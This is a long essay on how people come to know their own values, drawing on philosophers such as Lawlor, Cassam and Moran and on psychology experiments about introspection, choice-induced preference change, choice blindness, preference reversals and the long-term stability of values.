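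Sometimes a person should feel estranged from a desire. If Ana learns that she teaches largely to be admired, and thinks admiration is no reason to do anything, we can hardly expect her to embrace the desire. She may still be better off knowing about it. Lawlor (2008), in *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes*, argues that people gain a kind of psychological freedom by discovering their own beliefs as causes. The same is plausible for desires, since Ana can start to resist hers once she knows about it.

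### Working it out from promptings

Lawlor's main example is Katherine, who is watching her small son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She doesn't know whether she wants a second child, but she feels there is a fact to find out. Putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she notices herself lingering over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance turns out to be pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying "I think I want another" to see whether it sticks. If it doesn't, she may notice that the child she imagines is always like the one she has, and conclude that she really wants to have *him* all over again.

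Katherine is asking why she keeps thinking about babies, not whether having another would be a good idea. Lawlor calls this *causal self-interpretation*, because Katherine infers a desire as the likely cause of her thoughts, images and feelings. Two signs suggest that she has found the right desire. It explains what has been going through her head, and once she accepts it, her imaginings change, so that she feels hope instead of envy and starts to wonder how they might manage another baby. Neither sign is conclusive. Some people are so uncomfortable with uncertainty that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it. Others try out a provisional answer, as Katherine might by keeping the baby clothes for now.

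Lawlor concludes that Moran confuses the question of what to want with the question of what one *does* want. Katherine could have good reasons to decide against a second child and still want one. She may even need to know whether she wants one before she can decide, because that is one of the things she should consider. This seems right about desires but less clearly right about values. Valuing something usually includes thinking it worthwhile, and the natural way to find out whether you think something is worthwhile is to think about it.

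In the draft chapter *Knowing Yourself*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam nevertheless applies Lawlor's account to values. He distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, from *substantial* self-knowledge of your character, values, emotions or abilities. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort, and other people can reasonably challenge it. According to a review of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, he contrasts real people with *homo philosophicus*, a supremely rational creature. Moran's method would suit this creature well, since its attitudes would always follow its reasons.

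Cassam doesn't think people learn their values just by watching what they do. Friedrich Engels drank heavily and lived extravagantly, but it would be hard to deny that he was a socialist. A man might treat everyone impeccably but feel solidarity only with people of his own race. When the British politician Tony Benn asked himself in an early diary whether he was a socialist, he needed to consider what he wanted and how he tended to explain political events, as well as how he lived.

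Cassam also discusses Marcel, the narrator of Proust's novel, who analyses his feelings carefully and concludes that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has gone, and is in anguish. Martha Nussbaum argues that Marcel didn't love Albertine while he was denying it, and that his love partly consists of his suffering. Cassam replies that people can love someone while denying it, just as they can be jealous while denying it. He adds that Marcel still has to interpret his anguish, because people also suffer when they lose someone they merely depend on. Cassam's account is more convincing, since it explains how Marcel could have been wrong before the news and could still be wrong after it.

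### What Tom knows

Tom has answered the deliberative question. If he were fully rational, his feelings and conduct would follow his answer, and he would know what he valued. Since they don't, Moran could say that Tom's attitude is not yet controlled by his reasons, so he can't properly avow it. That diagnosis is reasonable, but Tom can't reach it by thinking about his family again, because he would get the same sincere answer every time.

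Schwitzgebel thinks transparency works for trivial attitudes, such as preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate, but not for people's central values. He compares people like Tom to Ralph, a philosophy professor who argues sincerely that men and women are equally intelligent, but is more surprised when a woman makes a clever comment than when a man does. Schwitzgebel says Ralph is in an *in-between* state, where he neither quite believes in this equality nor quite fails to. People who have watched Ralph teach may see this better than he does.

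One could object that Ralph does believe in equality but doesn't act on his belief. This objection is weaker for values, because valuing involves emotions and decisions as well as beliefs. Tom believes that his family should come first, but he isn't sorry to miss dinner with them, and he doesn't treat missing it as a reason to refuse when a client wants a late meeting. He no doubt values his family, but it is at best half true that he values it more than his work.

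Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found a similar gap when they asked philosophy professors what proportion of students' emails they answered, and then sent them emails that seemed to come from students. Professors who had claimed to answer at least 98% answered 64%, and those who had given lower estimates answered 57%. Their descriptions of themselves predicted only 1.1% of the variation in what they did. A disorganised professor might still care about students, so this doesn't directly test whether people know their values, but it is a reason not to rely on Tom's own account of how he lives.

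Observing oneself is also difficult, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Tom may work long hours because he is afraid of losing his job, because he wants to pay for his children's education, or because he is weak-willed. His feelings can help to distinguish these cases. If he sits at his desk at eight in the evening feeling wretched about missing bedtime, he probably does put his family first and is acting against his own values. If he is relieved whenever a meeting gives him an excuse to stay, he probably doesn't. But Tom would prefer to believe that he puts his family first, and he may selectively remember the evenings that support this. Schwitzgebel tries to check his own self-deception with simple counts, such as how many appointments he has forgotten, and Tom could similarly count how often he eats dinner with his family. Schwitzgebel warns, however, that people can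 pick the counts that flatter them.

### When giving reasons leads people astray

Even someone less divided than Tom may reach a poor answer by thinking about reasons. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and a control group wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and was unexpectedly allowed to choose one to take home.

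The students who gave reasons liked the paintings less and the humorous posters more than the control group did. On a nine-point scale, they gave the Monet an average of 6.59, compared with 7.48 in the control group, and a cartoon of animals in a balloon 6.17, compared with 3.88. Of the students who gave reasons, 14 of 22 (64%) took home a painting, compared with 20 of 21 (95%) in the control group. About 25 days later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a standardised scale, the students who had given reasons averaged 0.26 below the midpoint, and the control group averaged 0.26 above it.

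Wilson and colleagues suggest that it is easier to say what is good about a funny cat than what is good about a Monet. In their account, the students adopted the attitude that their stated reasons implied, but their usual way of looking at pictures returned over the next few weeks. Some results fit this explanation only loosely. Students who gave reasons but still chose a painting were also less satisfied than the controls who chose one (−0.10 compared with 0.23), although they should have had little to regret. The groups were too small to settle the matter, since only six of the students who answered the phone had given reasons and taken a humorous poster.

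In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and found that those who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts. They found a similar effect when 243 students evaluated college courses. But someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, which is why the poster study measured the students' own satisfaction.

Later evidence is thin and mixed. A JoVE teaching video by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel demonstrates the jam study and shows an average correlation with the experts of nearly 0.6 among controls and less than 0.2 among people who gave reasons. However, Thorsteinson and Withrow's *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (2009) found no significant difference when people gave reasons before rating their options. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* (2009) reports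 failures to replicate the related claim that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. The poster study itself seems to have had no direct replication, so its result is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed.

Moran could reply that the researchers asked students to explain what they felt, whereas deliberation is about what is worth liking. But about three-quarters of the reasons they wrote down concerned the posters' colours and other content, which they would also have considered when deliberating. A better reply is that the effect was strongest among students who had taken few art courses, though the difference from other students was not statistically significant. After ten years at the school, Ana can probably trust her reasons for valuing teaching more than she could in her first week, when the easiest advantages to name were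 the holidays and the pension.

Wilson and colleagues don't think people should stop reflecting. They cite evidence that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes the way explaining it does. Katherine starts by doing roughly this, but she then has to interpret what she notices. The experiments also didn't study people trying to find out whether they wanted a child.

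### Deciding, then checking

People know some parts of their values by deliberating and others by observing themselves. Tom, for example, can tell whether he thinks his family should come first by thinking about the question. But he has to observe himself to find out whether he feels that way, and whether the belief still influences him when a client phones at six. He can therefore make a commitment by deliberating, then observe whether it affects how he feels and acts.

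Suppose a father resolves to be home by six every Wednesday. His decision settles what he is trying to do, which his past record can't settle. After three months he counts how often he kept to it. He asks his wife what he was like on those evenings, since she may have noticed things he would rather not notice. He also considers whether he was disappointed or relieved when his daughter had a rehearsal and wouldn't be there. If the commitment is taking hold, he should be thinking less about whether to go home and more about what to cook.

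Suppose Tom got home on nine Wednesdays out of twelve and was bored on all nine. He may just need longer, like Chantal, the teacher in de Beauvoir's story whose feelings lagged behind her new values. Or he may have concluded that family comes first only because he thought a decent father had to. Counting more Wednesdays won't tell him which. He has to think again about his family and his work, taking his boredom into account. Corbi (2007) argues that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between deliberating and observing oneself takes place *within* deliberation. Tom's case supports this, because his boredom is evidence about him but also bears on what he should do. Perhaps he should take the children climbing instead of playing another board game.

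Cassam similarly argues that thinking can both change an attitude and reveal it. If Tom comes to see his daughter's music as interesting in its own right, that thought is part of caring about the music, and he can also infer from that thought that he cares.

Checking can go too far. If Tom spends every Wednesday dinner monitoring whether he is enjoying it, he won't pay much attention to his children, and if he reconsiders his commitment every week, he has hardly committed himself. He would do better to check rarely and treat the question as settled in between.

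The checks also can't show what Tom valued before he started. If by spring he looks forward to Wednesdays, he may have uncovered an attachment that years of overwork had hidden, or he may have formed a new one by going home. He might even have noticed that he keeps turning up and inferred that he likes these evenings, as psychologists who accept *self-perception theory* would suspect.

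## Does choosing something make a person value it?

If Tom starts looking forward to his Wednesdays at home, it may be simply because he chose them. Sartre thought that actions form feelings, and psychologists have tested a more modest version of this claim since the 1950s, mostly by having people choose between things like posters or snacks. They call it *choice-induced preference change* when people like an option more because they chose it, or less because they rejected it.

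### Brehm's experiment and two explanations

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as a toaster and a portable radio. Each woman chose one of two items to take home, then rated everything again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists call this widening gap the *spreading of alternatives*, and the procedure of rating, choosing and rating again the *free-choice paradigm*.

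Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions don't fit together. A woman who takes the toaster gives up whatever was good about the radio and accepts whatever is bad about the toaster. According to Festinger, this makes her uneasy, and she relieves the unease by coming to think that the toaster was clearly better.

In 1967 Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which could explain why people value what they choose without assuming that choosing causes discomfort. According to the theory, people often infer their own attitudes from their behavior, as an observer would. For example, a woman who notices that she chose a toaster concludes that she must like it. Bem thought people do this mainly when their inner feelings are weak or unclear.

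Both theories predict the same ratings, but they describe Tom differently. If Festinger is right, Tom talks himself into enjoying Wednesdays because he doesn't want to have given up work for nothing. If Bem is right, Tom is drawing an ordinary conclusion from evidence, and he could be wrong if he goes home because his wife insists.

### How a choice can seem to change liking

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that Brehm's procedure can produce spreading even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose Ana rates some art prints on a ten-point scale. Her true liking is 5.3 for a harbour scene and 4.7 for a still life, but ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 5. When she has to choose, she will probably take the harbour scene. Her second ratings will be imprecise too, but over many such pairs they will average 5.3 and 4.7. The chosen print seems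 to have gained 0.3 and the rejected one to have lost 0.3, a spread of 0.6, although Ana likes each print exactly as much as before. The spread appears because her first ratings missed a difference in liking that influenced her choice and, on average, showed up in her second ratings.

When she picks the still life, the spread averages −0.6. If she picks the print she likes more three times out of four, the overall average is 0.3. The average stays above zero as long as she picks the print she likes more over half the time.

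Brehm included a control group that rated the items twice without choosing between them, but this doesn't solve the problem. Researchers who used such groups usually excluded choosers who picked the item they had rated lower, as about a quarter of people do. They couldn't exclude the matching quarter of the control group, because they never learned what those people would have chosen.

The same mistake affected a study of four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child chose between two stickers that they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers inferred that rejecting it had made them like it less. But if a child already preferred the chosen sticker (A) to the rejected one (B), there are three possible orders of preference once the third sticker (C) is included: ABC, ACB and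 CAB. B ranks above C in only one of them, so even children whose preferences never changed would take B only about a third of the time.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and found the usual spreading. The spread was larger after difficult choices than after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had taken as a sign of dissonance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is false in general, because fixed preferences can also produce no spread or a negative one. The theorem still holds when the two initial ratings are equal, as Ana's are. They also agree that researchers should abandon the original design.

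### Designs that remove the artefact

Chen and Risen's own solution was to find out what the control group would have chosen. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking and half chose after it. Among those who chose before it, the two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who chose after it, the prints moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, although the choice came too late to affect either ranking. The difference between the groups was not significant.

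The students in that study had only a small chance of receiving their chosen print, so perhaps they had little to justify. In a second study, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Other researchers designed experiments in which existing preferences couldn't determine the choice. Sharot and colleagues, in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people choose between holiday destinations they couldn't see. People's ratings still shifted towards the destination they believed they had picked, but not when a computer decided for them. Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe a design that uses two similar items. The person chooses between one item and something they dislike, and between the other item and something they love. They will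 almost certainly choose the first item and reject the second, so the experimenter can, in effect, decide at random which item is chosen and which is rejected.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had removed the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, supported the effect, and the researchers found no evidence that it resulted from journals publishing only successful studies. So choosing seems to change how much people like things by a modest amount.

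Choosing something may not always make a person value it more. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does Choice Change Preferences?*, found no such effect in a large preregistered experiment on risky options. Perhaps people have less room to reinterpret a gamble than an option such as a holiday. Where the effect does occur, it can last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated the holiday destinations they had chosen more highly three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves.

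The effect also appears in infants who can't yet talk. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 of them. After choosing between two options, the infants tended to avoid the one they had passed over, and the researchers ruled out both a preference for novelty and existing attitudes to the options as explanations. Infants have no reputation for good judgement to protect and little self-image, so elaborate self-justification is an unlikely explanation in their case. Adults may have further reasons to defend what they chose.

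### Changing one's mind before choosing

Even a real change in liking may not be caused by the choice itself. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, propose that much of the change happens while people are still deciding. If two options seem about equally good, people think harder about both, revise their opinions, and choose once they feel confident enough.

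Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly, mostly for their taste. When she has to choose between them, she can't decide by taste, so she considers which is healthier and takes the orange. She later rates the orange higher because she is still thinking about health. On this account, she chose the orange because she had come to prefer it, and she would have preferred it even if someone else had taken it first.

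Lee and Daunizeau tested their proposal on 123 people, who rated 108 sweet snacks twice, said how sure they were of each rating, and chose between pairs of snacks. The spread was 5.0 points for those who made their choices between the two rounds of rating and 2.6 for those who made them afterwards, so the artefact could account for about half of it. The spread was larger when people were confident in their choice, but if they were reducing dissonance, it should have been larger when they were unsure. It was also larger when they had been unsure of their first ratings, as one would expect if they were still working out what they liked.

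This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because noise can also produce such patterns. The link with confidence was only just significantly stronger than in the control group (p = 0.049), and the link with unsure ratings was not significantly stronger. *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023) reports a more direct test. Some participants had to rate both snacks on the screen before reporting which one they preferred. The ratings had already spread apart by then, and they moved part of the way back soon afterwards.

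Lee and Daunizeau accept that dissonance may still contribute, and they compare Sharot's experiments to estimate how much. The spread was 0.38 after ordinary choices, 0.11 when people chose only after both ratings, and 0.07 after blind choices, where there was nothing to deliberate about. This suggests that most of the real change comes from deliberating. However, people who choose blindly also have less to justify, so blind choices may understate the effect of dissonance after ordinary choices.

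Suppose Ana is choosing between law and teaching. She thinks for the first time about spending every day with children, and teaching appeals to her more as a result. A defender of the detection view, which holds that values are discovered, can say that she noticed something about teaching, or about herself, that she had overlooked. Researchers who measured her values before and after the choice would attribute the change to choosing, although choosing only prompted her to think.

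### Defending a choice one never made

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to separate the belief that one has chosen something from the choice itself. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. By the most generous count, people noticed only a third of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

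The participants then saw all the pairs again. When there had been no swap, they chose the face they had originally picked 93% of the time. After a swap, they did so 57% of the time, even counting the swaps they had noticed. Existing preferences can't explain this difference, because the experimenter decided which choices to swap, so the result isn't the artefact Chen and Risen described.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that many people in these experiments do detect the swap, but that some of them don't report it. They may be embarrassed or assume they made a mistake. This weakens the claim that people are blind to their own choices, but it doesn't explain why they later prefer the face they rejected.

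Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested something closer to personal values in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with moral statements, such as that a society should put its citizens' personal integrity before their welfare. A slip of paper on the page then stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing two statements with the opposite meaning beside the original ratings. When people read out and discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals, often with coherent arguments. People who said they had strong moral opinions noticed no more reversals than anyone else. However, the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's morals had changed by the next day.

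In the first experiment of *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 participants to mark on a scale how far they agreed with 12 political proposals. A tablet secretly moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of the scale, and participants accepted about half of these changes. When they answered those questions again a few minutes later, 73% of their answers were on the opposite side from their original ones, and a week later 41% still were. For questions the tablet had not altered, the figures were 11% and 12%.

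The 41% probably overstates the effect, because people are more likely to accept a false answer on a question they don't care much about. Counting every altered answer, including those people corrected, is fairer and shows a real but much smaller effect. Altered answers moved about 13 points further on a 100-point scale than unaltered ones, and the difference fell to under 5 points after a week.

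Two studies of elections got different results on whether such changes affect a person's deeper loyalties. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers just before a Swedish election so that their views seemed to match those of the opposing coalition. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 10% then switched from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure with 56 people in Argentina. These participants also missed most of the changes, but nobody who had a candidate switched to the other one. Several said that they felt too strongly against the other party, or that the questions didn't cover what they really believed. In a much larger online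 version, 5.0% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, but the difference was not significant.

### Whether the choice has to be free

Another classic test of dissonance theory is called *induced compliance*. Researchers get people to write an essay against their own opinion, and tell some of them that they are free to refuse. In earlier experiments, those who felt free came to agree with their essays more than those who felt they had no choice. Festinger's followers explained that someone who is made to write an essay has an excuse for it, and so feels little dissonance.

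In 2024, Vaidis and colleagues published a replication by 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. But those who felt free to refuse moved no further than those who didn't. This result is a serious problem for the standard account of dissonance and for the view that freely choosing something is what makes a person value it.

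The result suggests that arguing for a position accounts for much of the effect, and some choice-blindness research supports this. In Strandberg's experiments, people who had to explain the false answers changed their views considerably more than people who only had to confirm them. A grant report published by Fundação Bial, a Portuguese foundation, found no large difference when the researchers dropped the deception and people knew the answer they were explaining wasn't theirs. Being asked about a view may also affect it. If arguing does matter this much, Ana's years of explaining to former colleagues why teaching matters may have shaped her values more than resigning did.

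Freedom does seem to matter in the holiday experiments, where people's ratings changed only if they made the choice themselves. But when the computer chose, people had nothing to do or think about, whereas someone who reluctantly writes an essay still has to come up with arguments. It is therefore hard to tell whether people need to choose freely or just be involved.

### From snacks to a way of life

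Rating a snack a few points higher is much less than valuing it, because valuing involves emotions and lasting commitments, hardly any of which the experiments measured. The experiments also mostly offered options between which people were nearly indifferent. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference change through choice*, joke that no psychologist could shift people's preference for cake over death. More ordinary convictions also resist change. Strandberg's participants were most likely to make corrections when their answers were both extreme and confidently held, and about half of the Swedish voters whose intentions didn't change cited their ideology or how they had voted before.

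The findings therefore apply best to people whose values are still unsettled. If Ana finds teaching, medicine and music about equally appealing, choosing teaching may well make her like it a little more. It is less clear what the findings imply about Sartre's pupil, because he cared intensely about both of his options, unlike someone who mildly likes two prints and rates each a 5.

Choices about how to live could plausibly have much *larger* effects, since people have far more to justify and live with the results for decades. But most of the extra effect would probably come from what follows the choice. After resigning, Ana gets to know her pupils, becomes good at her job and makes friends in the staff room. She also makes thousands of smaller choices, whose effects may add up. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* found that people's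 choices in a long series were easiest to explain if each item became a little more valuable to them whenever they chose it and a little less valuable whenever they rejected it. That fits de Beauvoir's idea that a project takes hold through repetition, though the items were again food.

Where choosing does change liking in these experiments, it causes the extra liking rather than constituting it. Someone can choose a print and like it no more the next day. If choosing constituted the extra liking, there would have been no need to test in 43 studies whether the liking followed. Choice blindness shows this more clearly, because people came to prefer faces they had never chosen. They had made no choice that could constitute this preference, so it must have come from believing they had chosen those faces, or from defending the supposed choice.

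This doesn't refute the philosophers who think a choice can constitute something other than liking. On Cohen's view, the pupil's decision settles which of two existing claims will come first in his life. If Ana decides to put teaching ahead of music, she has a new priority immediately, even if she enjoys both exactly as much as before. Researchers could test whether she keeps to it by offering her a place in an orchestra that rehearses during school hours.

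## Are values stable, or assembled when people are asked?

Psychologists usually measure the values of large groups with a questionnaire, and they sometimes give the same people the same questionnaire years later. If people have values before anyone asks, their answers should be much the same both times. If they assemble their answers on the spot, small changes in the question should change the answers. Researchers have found both patterns, though mostly by asking different kinds of question.

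### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of the long-term research uses a model that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) lists its ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), have similar aims. Values far apart on the circle, such as benevolence and power, conflict.

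*Swedish consumers´ attitudes and values to genetic modification and conventional plant breeding* describes a common questionnaire that contains 21 short portraits of people. Respondents say how much each person resembles them. One portrait might describe someone who thinks it is important to help those around them, and a respondent can answer without having to decide whether they "value benevolence".

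These values are much broader than the ones Ana has been wondering about. If she left teaching for nursing, her score for benevolence might not change, so a stable score would not show that her attachment to teaching was stable.

### The same questions years later

Researchers measure stability by correlating people's answers at two times. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second.

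*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed adults from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of the ten values in seven waves, one to three years apart. The average correlation was about .53 between neighbouring waves and .44 between the first and last waves. Over that full period, the correlations for individual values ranged from .38 for power to .48 for self-direction.

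Values are probably more stable than a correlation of .53 after a year or two suggests, because the correlation after twelve years was still .44. If people's priorities had drifted between waves and nothing had pulled them back, the correlations would have multiplied, and six steps of about .53 would have left only about .02 after twelve years. Most of the disagreement between neighbouring waves was therefore probably temporary. People may have been tired, read a portrait differently or ticked the wrong box, but their answers varied around something that lasted.

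Values seem to become more stable with age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* used German panels, one of which began in 1990 with people who were 21 on average. Correlations between waves started at about .50. By the time these people were in their mid to late forties, the correlation for the conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) had risen from .46 to .72. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* found correlations of .71 to .78 between two waves and hardly any change in the averages, although the pandemic disrupted nearly everyone's life.

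The more important a value is to someone, the more stable it tends to be. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, which surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. Personality traits didn't show it, so a very talkative person's talkativeness was no steadier than anyone else's. We would expect the pattern for values if people protect what matters to them, and it fits Frankfurt's idea that a person who cares about something wants to go on caring about it.

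Values are still far from completely stable. Russo and colleagues cite evidence that values change most in adolescence, and that adults' values can shift when they go to university, become parents, migrate or live through a war. The correlation between earlier and later scores can also stay high when everyone's values change in the same way, because it depends only on people's positions relative to one another.

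### What twins can show

Researchers use twin studies to look for influences on values that precede the first questionnaire. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes, assuming that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings. *Heritability* is the proportion of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. A simple estimate doubles the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If benevolence scores correlated at .40 in identical twins and .25 in fraternal twins, for example, the estimate would be .30.

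According to Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, twin studies have shown that values and personality share some genetic influences. The researchers used DNA to give each participant a score that combined many genetic variants associated with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. The score's association with values rose and fell smoothly around Schwartz's circle, as expected if neighbouring values have similar origins and opposite ones conflict.

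This evidence doesn't show that a baby already values security. Genes might make a child anxious, the anxious child might find comfort in routine, and the adult might come to think that routine is worth protecting. Heritability describes differences within a population at a particular time, so Ana can't use it to work out how much of her own benevolence she inherited. Genes could influence how people construct answers as easily as they could influence stored values.

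### One student and two bets

The best-known evidence for construction comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each bet separately. The bets were for points worth real money. In an interview they transcribed, one participant answered as follows:

| | Long shot | Safe bet |
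|---|---|---|
| Winning | 11 chances in 36 of gaining 1,600 points | 35 chances in 36 of gaining 400 points |
| Losing | 25 chances in 36 of losing 150 points | 1 chance in 36 of losing 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
| Times he chose it | 0 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 |
| Final selling price | 550 points | 400 points |

The participant ranked the safe bet higher when he chose between the two bets, but ranked the long shot higher when he named the lowest price at which he would sell each. Someone who really held both rankings would be easy to exploit. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

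This pattern, called a *preference reversal*, was common. In the first experiment, with imaginary money, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Careless answers would have produced reversals in both directions, but 144 of the students never made the opposite reversal. When the researchers used real payoffs and pressed 11 students about their inconsistency, six readily changed an answer, three did so only after seeing how they could lose points, and two refused.

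Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people approach pricing and choosing differently. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the risk, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when they choose, so the chance of winning counts for more. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's review of later research, reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners. That supports the explanation, because a dinner doesn't give people a figure to start from.

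In a later study that Slovic describes, overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of reversals. A defender of stored preferences could take this as evidence that the student simply preferred the safe bet and was bad at pricing. But overpricing here only means that people priced the long shot above the sum they would have chosen in its place, which doesn't show that their choices reflected what they really wanted any better than their prices did. Reversals did disappear in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Those people may have learned to report a preference they already had, or formed one.

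Few people care deeply about bets of this kind, but Slovic gives examples closer to personal values. When people compared two road safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. In another study, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. It is hard to tell from these answers how much anyone valued clean air compared with a computer, but they give no reason to conclude that nobody valued clean air.

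### Between a full list and a few basic values

Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* describes a range of positions. At one end, people have fully formed values for whatever anyone might ask, and a good question only has to bring them out. At the other end, people have a few basic values and must derive an answer to each specific question from them. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic take a position near the second end, arguing that people can't know what they want in every possible situation and look for cues when working it out, including cues from people who want to manipulate them.

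On this view, what a person values is different from the answer she gives when asked about it. Ana may be completely settled in valuing her pupils' learning and still have no idea how much salary she would give up to have 20 children in a class instead of 30. She has to work that out, and she may notice different considerations depending on whether someone asks her to choose between two contracts or to name a sum. Slovic quotes the conclusion of *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, that people who design surveys of such matters should work as architects who build a defensible answer, not as archaeologists who uncover one. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade suggest that people have *attitudes* where economists expect preferences. Ana could strongly favour small classes without having any particular amount of salary she would give up for them.

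Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, thinks researchers have overstated how much people construct their preferences. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his argument, he says they have often used methods that maximise the chance of finding construction. He thinks people also have *inherent* preferences, which may lie dormant until a person encounters the right object, and which have most influence when people experience a thing instead of reading about it. For example, someone who has never eaten coriander might give almost any answer when asked how much they would like it, but if it tastes of soap to them, they will find that out when they first eat it, regardless of how it was described.

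*Preference construction and preference stability* replies that Simonson's notion of an inherent preference is unclear, and that context can affect an experience as well as the prediction of it. For example, a diner may enjoy a wine more because it came in an expensive-looking bottle. Simonson is still right that experience can correct an answer in a way that another survey can't. When Ana first taught a class, she may already have been disposed to enjoy it, even though no questionnaire at the law firm would have revealed this. But to value teaching, she also had to come to see it as a source of reasons, so she would still have had to form the value even if she discovered a dormant preference.

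### Experiments that shift values

Broad values look much steadier than prices, but researchers can change them too. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, from 14 articles, that tried to change how important people considered some of Schwartz's values. The experiments generally succeeded, with mostly small to medium effects.

Arieli, Grant and Sagiv had Israeli students spend half an hour on exercises about benevolence. The students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us think, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. Afterwards they rated concern for others as more important, by 0.53 standard deviations. In an experiment that measured values again four weeks later, the effect was 0.43. Maio and colleagues showed students an invented ranking of values, which they attributed to the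 students' peers. Students moved towards the values ranked first and gave less importance to those opposite them in the circle, so the values kept their places in the circle even when their importance changed.

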